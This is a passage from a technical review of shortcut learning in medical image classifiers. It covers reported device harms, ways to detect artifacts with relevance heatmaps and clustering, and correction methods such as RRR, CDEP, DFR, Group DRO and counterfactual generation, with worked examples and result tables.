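General figures on harm from medical AI are hard to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses. The FDA data in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* contain 489 adverse events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Neither source gives the number of patients the devices were used on, so readers cannot calculate a rate per patient. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions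 whether the FDA's reporting system, which predates these products, can capture the kinds of problems they cause.

The TruDi system, which guides instruments during sinus operations, shows how difficult it is to assign blame even after an injury. It is not a diagnostic classifier, and it had eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury before its maker added AI. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA received at least 100 afterwards, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Reuters could not verify their allegations, according to its article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, and the device's current owner replied that the reports show only that it was in use when something went wrong. The body that handles negligence claims against the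 NHS in England has also received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez.

There may be no documented case because shortcuts rarely cause harm, perhaps because clinicians overrule the worst errors or developers find them first. But the same absence would be expected if the harm were common, because to report a case, someone has to discover the missed disease, remember that a classifier contributed to the decision, suspect the classifier and identify the artifact. In the invented clinic, the classifier missed 14 marked melanomas, 12 because of the shortcut and two that it would have missed anyway, but each of the 14 patients' files would look like an ordinary missed melanoma.

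## What must be known about a bias before it can be corrected

To remove a shortcut, a developer has to supply information that the images and their diagnoses do not contain. If the artifact is a ruler beside a mole, this could be an outline of the ruler in every photograph, a list of the photographs with a ruler, or a dermatologist's opinion of some altered photographs. The effort required varies a great deal, and some of this information cannot be produced for certain artifacts. For example, a colour cast has no outline to draw.

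### What each correction requires

The input that takes the most work to produce is a pixel mask, an outline of the artifact in one image. The Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) method penalises a network for being sensitive to the pixels inside the mask, so someone has to draw a mask for each affected image.

Labelling an artifact takes little effort, because a person only has to say whether it is there. Three related Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods use such labels to find a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in latent space that represents the artifact. A-ClArC adds the artifact to every image's activations and retrains the later layers, P-ClArC removes the artifact from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the artifact. These methods need labels for only a representative part of the data, but they also need access to the activations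 of an inner layer, which a hospital that has bought a finished product may not have.

Two other methods need group labels. These labels add no work per image, since the diagnoses are already known, but the methods differ in how many images need one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight in training to the groups on which the network does worst, and it needs a label for every training and validation image. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a sample with the same number of images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this sample. In Delzer and Bender's Camelyon17 experiment, the sample had 32 of the 800 training images, eight from each group.

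Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no labels, but it needs an expert and a generative model that can produce realistic images. The generative model alters each image just enough to change the classifier's diagnosis, and the expert gives the correct diagnosis for the altered image. If a pink cast is enough to turn "cancerous" into "healthy", the expert will say that the tissue is still cancerous, and CFKD adds the pink image to the training data with that diagnosis. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each of their 1,000 training and validation images. At five seconds per image, a human expert would have needed about five and a half hours to judge all 4,000. In the experiment, a network trained on balanced data took the expert's place, so the results do not show the effect of human mistakes.

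Correction is harder when a whole group is missing from the data. Suppose a clinic has images of harmless moles with and without ink, but no melanoma with ink. The ClArC methods can still compare the harmless moles with each other. If every harmless mole has ink and no melanoma does, two groups are missing, and comparing ink with no ink also compares harmless with malignant. The resulting CAV would represent both differences. DFR and Group DRO fail if even one group is missing, because there are no images from that group to sample or weight. CFKD can fill the gap with generated images, and Delzer and Bender cite earlier work in which it reduced a bias even though artifact and diagnosis matched perfectly. Delzer and Bender did not test RRR, but its penalty refers only to pixels, so a missing group should not prevent its use.

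| Method | Information about the bias | Access to the network | Unlocalised artifacts | A whole group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Pixel masks | Gradients down to the pixels | No | Should work |
| A-ClArC | Artifact labels for a representative subset | An inner layer; retraining of later layers | Yes | Works if one diagnosis has images with and without the artifact |
| P-ClArC | As for A-ClArC | An inner layer; retraining often optional | Yes | As for A-ClArC |
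| RR-ClArC | As for A-ClArC | An inner layer and its gradients; retraining | Yes | As for A-ClArC |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced sample | Last layer | Yes | Does not work |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images | All weights | Yes | Does not work |
| CFKD | An expert's judgement of generated images | Retraining, plus a generative model | Yes, if the generative model can reproduce them | Works, even with two groups missing |

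The artifact labels also have to be yes or no, even when the artifact is a matter of degree. For the ovarian follicles, someone had to choose the size above which a follicle counts as large, and many of the images were close to that cutoff.

Developers also need labels to choose a method's settings, such as the layer to correct or the strength of the penalty. Delzer and Bender chose the settings of the label-based methods by average-group accuracy on the validation images. Each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

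### Relevance heatmaps

All of this assumes that someone already knows what the artifact is. When nobody does, developers often start with heatmaps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a heatmap by dividing the network's output among the activations that led to it, then dividing each activation's share among the activations of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. If activation $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to activation $j$ in the next layer, its relevance is

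$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

For example, the toy classifier with the score $a_1 - 2a_2$ gives −0.5 to a melanoma with $a_1 = 1.5$ and a patch beside it ($a_2 = 1$). By the formula, the relevance of $a_1$ is $(1.5/{-0.5}) \times (-0.5) = 1.5$ and that of $a_2$ is −2, which match the contributions of the lesion and the patch to the score. The method then divides the 1.5 among the lesion's pixels and the −2 among the patch's pixels, keeping the total at −0.5 in every layer. On the heatmap, a developer would see that the lesion counts towards melanoma and the patch counts more strongly against it.

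Each heatmap explains the classifier's output for a single image, and most images may not contain the artifact. If the artifact appears in 1% of images, a developer who looks at heatmaps for 50 random images has about a 60% chance of seeing no image that contains it.

### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) lets a developer examine thousands of heatmaps at once by grouping similar ones. It starts by measuring the similarity of each pair of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example with

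$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they become more different. Each heatmap keeps its links to its nearest neighbours, and the other similarities become 0. This gives a graph in which links join images that the classifier handles in similar ways.

The next step is to compute eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the sum of each image's similarities. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues vary little between linked images, and their entries give each image a few coordinates to replace the thousands of pixels in its heatmap. If the graph consisted of two separate pieces, one of heatmaps centred on the lesion and one of heatmaps centred on a watermark, these eigenvectors would be constant within each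 piece, so all the images in a piece would have the same coordinates. Real graphs are messier, but images with similar heatmaps still end up close together. A clustering algorithm, or a person looking at a two-dimensional plot, can then separate the groups.

Someone then has to look at the images in each cluster, since an unusual cluster may come from a genuine but rare sign of disease. It also helps to analyse one diagnosis at a time, because otherwise the clusters may reproduce the diagnoses.

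Clustering pixel heatmaps works best for artifacts that always appear in the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied SpRAy to a skin lesion classifier. Among the pixel heatmaps of melanomas, those for images with a black circular border formed a cluster, but those for images with rulers were scattered across the plot because the rulers lay in different places. The ruler images grouped together when the researchers instead clustered the relevance of an inner layer's activations, taking the maximum over all positions. The same approach gave a clear cluster of chest X-rays that they had brightened, so it can also work for artifacts that have no specific location.

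Pahde and colleagues also clustered the network's neurons, the units that each compute one activation, by how the network used them. They identified what each neuron responded to by looking at the images for which it mattered most. This revealed neurons that responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. It helped much less with the brightened X-rays, because a person could not easily see what the example images had in common.

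Looking for outliers can also fail when an artifact is too common. Pahde and colleagues added a burst of noise to half of the electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings with one heart condition. SpRAy put these recordings in a coherent cluster, but nothing marked the cluster as unusual. The researchers had to use another technique, which groups all the images or recordings of one class by the classifier's typical patterns of reasoning. In one group, which contained half of the test recordings, the classifier relied on the noise.

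### How well the labels match the truth

SpRAy can also supply the artifact labels that most corrections require, by giving every image in a cluster the same label. Delzer and Bender tested this on nine dataset versions whose true labels they knew. For each group, they measured the percentage of images SpRAy put in it that belonged there. The figures below are for the group with the lowest percentage.

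| Task and unwanted feature | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares, background brightness | 81.8 | 98.4 |
| Smiling faces, opacity of a watermark | 20.0 | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17, colour cast of the hospital | No usable labels | 64.5 |
| Blond faces, gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Ovarian follicles, size (one version only) | 63.4 | |

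The labels for the synthetic squares were nearly perfect. Even the 81.8% came from only two wrong images in a group of 11. For the watermark, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there, and it missed four of the group's ten true members. A sample balanced using these labels would therefore be far from balanced, and a CAV computed from them could partly represent whatever the 24 wrongly included images had in common. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, about two thirds of the healthy images had the right label, compared with the half expected from guessing.

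To get the labels behind these results, Delzer and Bender tried different layers and settings, plotted the output and drew the clusters by hand. Of the standard clustering algorithms, only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the labels. The figures are therefore better read as what SpRAy can achieve when guided by someone who already knows the feature.

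The data, however, were unusually difficult. Each rare group in the symmetric versions had only ten images across training and validation. Pahde and colleagues inserted their artifacts into 10 to 50% of the images or recordings with one diagnosis, which gave SpRAy many more examples to group. A developer with a large archive will probably get better labels than Delzer and Bender did for the watermark, though nobody seems to have measured how label quality changes with the number of examples.

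### From a few flagged images to many

A developer may need only a few correct labels to start. Reveal2Revise is a four-step cycle in which a developer finds a bias, describes it in terms of the network's activations, corrects the network and tests it again. Pahde and colleagues extended the first two steps so that a developer can use a handful of flagged images to produce labels and masks for a whole dataset.

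The developer starts with a few images from a suspicious cluster and computes a CAV $h$ that distinguishes them from other images. Every remaining image $x$ with activations $a(x)$ then gets a bias score,

$$s_{\text{bias}} = h^{\top} a(x),$$

which is high when its activations lie far along the direction of the artifact. A person inspects the highest-scoring images among those labelled as free of the artifact and corrects any wrong labels. The developer computes a new CAV from the corrected labels and repeats the process until the labels stop changing. Most of the dataset never needs a close look.

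For localised artifacts, the CAV can also be used to produce masks. Multiplying each activation by the corresponding entry of $h$ gives numbers that sum to the bias score, and LRP can trace these back to the pixels. The result is a heatmap of the artifact rather than of the diagnosis. An automatic threshold turns this heatmap into a mask that RRR can use.

Pahde and colleagues applied the extended cycle to four medical datasets: 25,331 skin images, 10,662 images from endoscopies of the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 ECG recordings. They reported retrieval results for the three image datasets. The table gives average precision, which is the share of images that are truly affected, counted from the top of the list down to each affected image and then averaged over all the affected images. A perfect ranking scores 1. The results are for the third of four blocks of layers in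 a ResNet50 network, and the last column is for the single neuron that did best on validation images.

| Artifact | Origin | CAV | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster beside a mole | Real | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler beside a mole | Real | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Pacemaker in a chest X-ray | Real | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Black circle around a lesion | Inserted | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp on an endoscopy image | Inserted | 0.96 | 0.83 |
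| Increased brightness of a chest X-ray | Inserted | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The choice of layer matters for some artifacts. In another network, VGG16, the average precision for pacemakers was 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one, while brightness was easy to detect in all the layers tested. CAVs were usually better than single neurons, but in the last block of the ResNet50, the best neuron scored 0.95 for pacemakers and the CAV 0.77.

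Several of the highest-scoring images without an artifact label turned out to contain a ruler, a pacemaker or barely visible ink that the annotators had missed. Because these images were counted as errors, the scores for real artifacts may be slightly too low. A more serious limitation is that the results show how well a CAV ranks images but not how few flagged images are enough to start the cycle, or how many rounds of inspection it takes.

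The researchers tested the masks on the two inserted artifacts whose outlines they knew exactly. They measured overlap as the area shared by the computed and true masks divided by the total area the two cover. The best overlap was 0.68 for the timestamp and 0.16 for the black circle. The circle's score was low because the networks responded only to its edge, while the true mask covered the whole dark area.

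The low figure for the circle is less worrying than it looks, because a mask of the edge marks the pixels that the network uses, which are the ones a penalty has to act on. Pahde and colleagues used the computed masks for RRR and corrected the VGG16 skin classifier about as well as with the exact masks, but the ResNet50 somewhat less well.

### Describing artifacts in words

A cluster of images still leaves a person to work out what its members have in common. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, tried to get this answer in words. Their system uses a vision-language model, a network that takes an image and produces text, to write several descriptions of each image. A second model, CLIP, measures how well a text fits an image. If $s(c, x)$ is the fit between a description $c$ and the image $x$ it was written for, the description's score is

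$$R = \frac{s(c, x)}{\tau} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\,s(c,\, x_k)/\tau},$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the images of a batch that includes $x$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score distinguishes good fits from poor ones. "A brown spot on skin" fits nearly every photograph of a mole and scores low, while "a brown spot with a blue disc beside it" scores higher if few other images have a disc. The vision-language model then trains on pairs of descriptions to prefer the higher-scoring one, and the process repeats for ten rounds. It requires no diagnoses and no artifact labels.

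Xiang and colleagues trained the system on photographs of plants and animals, then used it on skin images without further training. Its descriptions revealed the coloured calibration patches that lie beside benign lesions in a widely used collection. It flagged 83.4% of the images that contained a patch (the recall), and 95.5% of the images it flagged did contain one (the precision). At these rates, in a collection with 1,000 patched images, it would find 834 and wrongly flag about 39 others.

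The researchers then removed the flagged images from the training data and retrained a simple linear classifier. This reduced the share of malignant images that patches caused the classifier to get wrong from 74.9% to 59.9%. One likely reason the error rate remained high is that the filter missed about a sixth of the patched images. If those images were also all benign, patches were rarer in the training data but still just as reliable a sign of a benign lesion.

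Written descriptions make human review easier, since a dermatologist can read "coloured disc" and know at once that it isn't a symptom. But they describe the images, not the classifier's reasoning, so a developer still has to test whether the classifier uses the feature. The scoring also favours features that distinguish one image from others. Mentioning a colour cast shared by half the images would add little to a description's score, so the system may overlook common artifacts, as a search for outliers can.

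### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A heatmap that highlights a ruler is convincing to someone who already suspects that the model relies on rulers, but a developer without that suspicion may not recognise the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted artifacts, then tested whether users who did not know what to look for could detect this from explanations. They tested heatmaps, concept-based measures and rankings of the training images by their influence on an output. All were ineffective when the artifact was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also suggest that a model relied on an artifact when it did not.

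Pahde and colleagues' results partly address this objection. They detected every artifact they considered, including the brightness shift, by clustering many explanations instead of reading them one at a time. But they had inserted some of these artifacts themselves and knew most of the others from earlier research, so this was not the blind test needed to address the objection fully.

Better evidence comes from features that nobody was looking for. When Delzer and Bender tried to separate the two hospitals in the symmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of some slides and appeared only in healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, SpRAy grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Both groupings count as failures in the table of label accuracy, but the bar and the background colour may have been real shortcuts. Delzer and Bender could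 not check because they had no labels for these features.

CFKD does not require anyone to name the artifact. The expert only has to say which diagnosis an altered image shows. This works if the expert can reliably recognise the disease and the generative model reproduces the artifact. If it smooths away a faint blur, for example, the blur will never appear in the altered images.

Developers can also label an artifact without seeing it. Hospital records often include the hospital, department and scanner that produced an image. Developers can use the hospital of origin as the artifact label for DFR, Group DRO or a CAV, as in Camelyon17, even if nobody knows how the scanner affects the image. Records rarely include a ruler or a drop of ink, but a person can see these once similar images are clustered together. Developers may discover an artifact that is neither visible nor recorded, such as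 an undocumented change in image-processing software, only when the classifier's accuracy drops on new images.

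## Corrections made through the images and the training data

A developer who has masks or labels for an artifact can use them to correct the classifier without knowing how the network represents the artifact internally. The developer can penalise the network for using the marked pixels, change how much each training image counts, or generate new images that break the spurious correlation.

### Penalising sensitivity to marked pixels

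RRR adds a penalty on gradients to the training loss. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the loss

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

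Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct diagnosis for image $n$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's predicted probability for diagnosis $k$, and $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of the image. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 inside the outline of the artifact and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The middle term is the sum, over the masked pixels, of the squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much this term counts. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

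Training changes only the network's weights, so the images keep their artifacts and the corrected network needs no masks for new patients. Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients on irrelevant pixels. They could instead have required large gradients on the relevant pixels, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

With two diagnoses, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities equals $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the score, where $p$ is the predicted probability of malignancy. The penalty is therefore strongest on images the network is confident about and vanishes where $p = 0.5$.

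The toy classifier with the score $a_1 - 2a_2$ shows the effect. The benign lesion has $a_1 = 0.5$ and a patch beside it, treated here as a single masked pixel with the value $a_2$. The score is −1.5, so $p$ is 0.18, the cross-entropy is 0.20 and the penalty is 1.61. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the total is about 1.8. If training shrinks the patch's weight from −2 to −1, the total falls to about 0.5, because the penalty almost disappears. If the weight shrinks to 0, the total rises to about 1.0, because the network classifies the lesion as malignant. For this one image, RRR would roughly halve the weight without removing it.

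The strength $\lambda_1$ determines how much of the shortcut remains, but ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to setting it when the validation images contain the same spurious correlation. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are of similar size. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

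Their main image test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The uncorrected network got 55% of the test images right. With masks marking the squares, it got 96% right, matching the same network's score on digits without squares. In a simpler test with tiny coloured images, masks for about 5% of the training images made the network switch rules. Fifty masks, or 0.2%, were enough when every training step included some of the masked images. These tests show that the penalty can work, but they used small networks and artificial artifacts, so they provide little evidence about medical images.

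RRR also makes training slower. An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight affects the loss. RRR needs an extra backward pass, all the way to the pixels, to compute the gradients in the penalty. The usual backward pass must then also compute how each weight affects those gradients, which requires differentiating a second time.

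Another weakness is that gradients measure only the effect of small changes. A network's output might hardly change when a patch's colour varies slightly, yet depend heavily on whether the patch is there. The network's gradients inside the mask would then be small, and RRR would barely penalise it.

### Penalising a region's whole contribution

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with a measure of how much a region contributes to the output. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the activations of each layer into a part that comes from the chosen pixels and a part that comes from everything else. At the last layer, this gives

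$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the score, $\beta(x)$ is the contribution of the chosen pixels and $\gamma(x)$ is the rest. The training loss then includes a penalty proportional to $|\beta(x) - \text{target}|$, and the target for an artifact is zero. When the toy classifier gives −0.5 to a melanoma with a patch, $\beta$ is −2 and $\gamma$ is 1.5. The penalty applies to the whole −2, even if small changes to the patch would have no effect.

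Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 skin images, of which 19,372 showed benign lesions. About half of the benign images contained colour patches, and none of the malignant ones did. A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour differed clearly from skin. The researchers then retrained the last layers of a VGG16 network.

| Training | AUC on test images without patches | AUC on all test images |
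|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Uncorrected, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP scored highest, but the test could not show whether it had removed the shortcut. The collection contains no melanomas with patches, which are the dangerous case, and a network's response to patches does not affect its results on images without them. Leaving the patched images out of training worked nearly as well as CDEP.

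RRR's settings probably contributed to its poor result. It needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches (the sets of images used in each training step) and could not try many values of $\lambda_1$. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports a separate comparison on skin images, in which RRR did not do the same damage. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on test images with patches and 88.4% on those without, RRR scored 94.2% and 88.1%, and CDEP scored 92.3% and 87.9%. Neither method improved much on the uncorrected network, and CDEP no longer scored higher than RRR.

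The skin experiment also shows that a mask corrects only the features it marks. The network trained with CDEP still used rulers, which by a rough count appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Müller and Berens warn that a network can even start using another spurious feature once a correction has removed the first.

Rieger and colleagues say CDEP takes less computation than gradient-based methods because it needs no second differentiation, but this depends on how developers use it. When the researchers trained a whole small network on the digits with grey squares, one pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a correction, 11.2 with RRR and 17.1 with CDEP. CDEP takes less computation when developers freeze the early layers and retrain only the later ones, a common way to correct an existing model. CDEP also needs separate rules for each type of layer. According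 to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a rival method, this may make CDEP difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which include many recent medical foundation models.

### Artifacts that cover the whole image

A mask says where an artifact is, which is no help if the artifact is everywhere. Suppose one hospital's scanner brightens every image. The mask then covers all $M$ pixels, and RRR penalises every gradient. If $g_d$ is the gradient at pixel $d$ and $\bar g$ is the average gradient, the penalty for one image is

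$$\sum_{d} g_d^2 = M\,\bar g^{\,2} + \sum_{d} (g_d - \bar g)^2 .$$

The first part measures the response to uniform brightening, since making every pixel brighter by a small amount $b$ changes the output by $bM\bar g$. The second part measures the response to patterns, which include the signs of disease. A full mask penalises both parts without favouring either.

The penalty on squared gradients tends to be larger for signs of disease than for overall brightness. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. For the output to rise by 1 when every pixel becomes one unit brighter, the gradient at each pixel only has to be 1/50,176, and the squares add up to about 0.00002. A sign of disease that covers 500 pixels needs a gradient of 1/500 at each of them to have the same effect, and the squares add up to 0.002, about a hundred times as much.

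CDEP can sometimes get around this. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. The uncorrected network and a network trained with RRR each got 0.2% of the test images right. The researchers then used CDEP to penalise the contributions of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the same penalty could do harm on an X-ray, where a brighter area may be fluid in the lungs.

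### Turning a written description into masks

The main obstacle to using RRR on localised artifacts is the work of drawing masks. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn et al., CVPR 2026) presents a method, LVLM-VA, that gets the masks from a vision-language model instead. An expert writes a short description of what each diagnosis looks like, and LVLM-VA applies it to individual images.

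The method first selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, assuming that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident outputs. These are also the images on which the RRR penalty is strongest. The method then computes a heatmap for each selected image and keeps the pixels that raised the score of the predicted diagnosis. A statistical procedure groups these pixels into a few clusters by position.

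The vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the original image, the clusters, an overlay of the two, the correct diagnosis and the expert's description. It then explains whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second prompt turns the explanation into a yes or no, and the clusters judged irrelevant become the mask. RRR then retrains the classifier on a mixture of masked and ordinary images, so that it keeps what it had learned about the disease.

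Koebler and colleagues tested LVLM-VA on two medical datasets with a ResNet50 network:

- The skin dataset had 1,800 training images for each diagnosis. Half of the benign images contained coloured bandages, compared with ten of the malignant ones.
- The knee dataset had 1,000 training X-rays, with or without moderate osteoarthritis. The researchers added hospital tags, the letters L or R, to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones.

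On the knee X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points over seven training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and average accuracy did not fall. Koebler and colleagues also report a significant gain on the skin images. Discarding images until all groups were the same size raised worst-group accuracy on the knee X-rays even more, but lowered overall accuracy considerably.

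The result depends heavily on the vision-language model. In the knee images, 87% of the clusters that GPT-4o labelled irrelevant were in fact irrelevant, compared with all of GPT-5's and only 42% of those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points with GPT-4o, 20 with GPT-5 and 9 with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of images shown to the model also matters. Of the confidently classified knee images that the method selected, 56% contained a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen knee images.

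The model could mark irrelevant features even when it could not identify the signs of disease. On the skin images, it located the lesion and marked everything else as irrelevant, including shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned. On the knee X-rays, it could not identify which part of the joint mattered, so it marked only the tags. In a survey, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with its choice of clusters in 88% of cases. They were familiar with medical imaging, but a radiologist might have judged the clusters differently.

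Some experts recognise a disease from long experience and may find it hard to describe in words. LVLM-VA also shares RRR's main limitation, because a cluster of pixels cannot isolate a colour cast any better than a hand-drawn outline can.

### Giving the rare groups more weight

Group labels avoid this limit because they say only whether an artifact is present. DFR uses them in the simplest way, by refitting the last layer's weights $w$ and constant $b$ to a balanced sample $B$:

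$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} \ell\big(w^{\top}a(x_i)+b,\; t_i\big).$$

Here $a(x_i)$ contains the activations of the last inner layer for image $i$, and $t_i$ is the diagnosis. Patches are equally common beside benign and malignant lesions in the balanced sample, so they no longer help predict the diagnosis. For the toy classifier, refitting would bring the weight of $a_2$ close to 0 and leave a score that depends on $a_1$.

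This works because the toy classifier has a separate activation for the lesion. DFR assumes that training has already produced features for the disease but given them too little weight. If the last inner layer held only the number $a_1 - 2a_2$, no new weight could separate the lesion from the patch. DFR can therefore do little for a network that has learned almost nothing except the artifact.

A balanced sample can also be too small to rule out weights that depend on the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender had only 32 balanced images for Camelyon17, while the last inner layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 activations. With so many more activations than images, there are almost always many sets of weights that classify the whole sample correctly, and some of them still depend on colour. Developers can reduce this risk by penalising large weights, but they cannot remove it without more images. Koebler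 and colleagues found no benefit from DFR on either of their medical datasets.

Group DRO retrains all the layers, and it replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,t_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, the usual algorithm adjusts the groups' weights after every step, raising those of groups with a high loss and lowering the others.

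In the symmetric Camelyon17 data, this changes which rule is best. The colour rule with 98% confidence has a loss of 0.02 on the images that fit the pattern and 3.91 on the exceptions, for an average of 0.10. A rule that uses only the tissue and gives every image an 80% probability of the correct diagnosis has a loss of 0.22 in every group. The colour rule is better under ordinary training because its average loss is lower (0.10 against 0.22), but the tissue rule is better under Group DRO because its worst-group loss is lower (0.22 against 3.91).

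Group DRO loses its advantage if the network memorises the exceptions. Their training loss then falls to nearly zero, which leaves no high-loss group to favour, even though the network still misdiagnoses new patients from that group. This is a particular risk when developers use Group DRO as a post-hoc correction, as Delzer and Bender did, instead of from the start of training, because the network may already have memorised the exceptions. A group may also have a high loss because its images are blurred or mislabelled, and Group DRO would then concentrate on errors that training cannot fix.

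### Generating the missing images

If the training data contain hardly any melanomas with patches, a developer can try to create some. CFKD does this by making the smallest realistic change to an image $x$ that alters the classifier's diagnosis:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(\tilde x)\neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images and $x'$ is the altered image, or counterfactual.

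Suppose the toy classifier is given a melanoma with $a_1 = 1.5$ and no patch. The generative model could change the diagnosis by making the lesion look benign, until $a_1$ falls below 0. An expert would agree that the altered lesion is benign, so this image reveals no shortcut. The generative model could instead add a patch, which lowers the score to −0.5. The expert would still call the lesion a melanoma, because the lesion has not changed. CFKD adds this image to the training data, labeled as a melanoma, and retrains the classifier on data that now include an example its patch rule gets wrong. Repeating the cycle can reveal further shortcuts, since the smallest change will usually involve only one of them.

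CFKD relies on the generative model to change the artifact without changing the disease. Whether it can is doubtful if it was trained on the same biased images. If nearly every purple slide in its training data showed cancer, the model might add cancerous tissue whenever it made a slide more purple. The expert would then confirm the new diagnosis, and the added images would repeat the spurious correlation. The expert can also misjudge an altered image, which adds a wrong diagnosis to the data. Even so, Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective of the methods they compared, using a simulated expert.

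*MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) repaints the surroundings of the disease instead. It starts with labelled images from one source and a few unlabelled images from the site where the classifier will be used. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, learns what backgrounds look like at the new site. It then repaints everything outside the lesion in the labelled images, and a classifier trains on both the original and repainted versions. The method needs an outline of the lesion but not of the artifact.

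Jin and colleagues tested repainting on skin images in which rulers were strongly associated with melanoma. Accuracy rose from 14.6% to 34.4% on images where the association didn't hold, but fell from 93.0% to 74.6% on images like the training data. On the first group, blacking out everything except the lesion gave slightly higher accuracy, 38.5%, though the confidence intervals overlapped. A classifier trained on a larger set with artifact labels reached 74.2% on that group, so repainting left most of the problem unsolved. One reason may be that repainting only partly broke the association, adding rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removing them from 46.9% of the malignant ones. For chest X-rays from a different hospital system, repainting raised the AUC from 0.490 to 0.546, which is still close to guessing.

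### Separating the artifact during training

Rebalancing changes how often a network sees each group but leaves it free to mix signs of disease with the artifact in its activations. Müller and Berens tested whether it helps to keep them apart, an approach called feature disentanglement. Their networks reduced each image to four numbers. Two of them, $z_1$, had to predict the disease, and the other two, $z_2$, had to predict the unwanted feature. The training loss was

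$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average cross-entropy of the two predictions and $D$ measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other.

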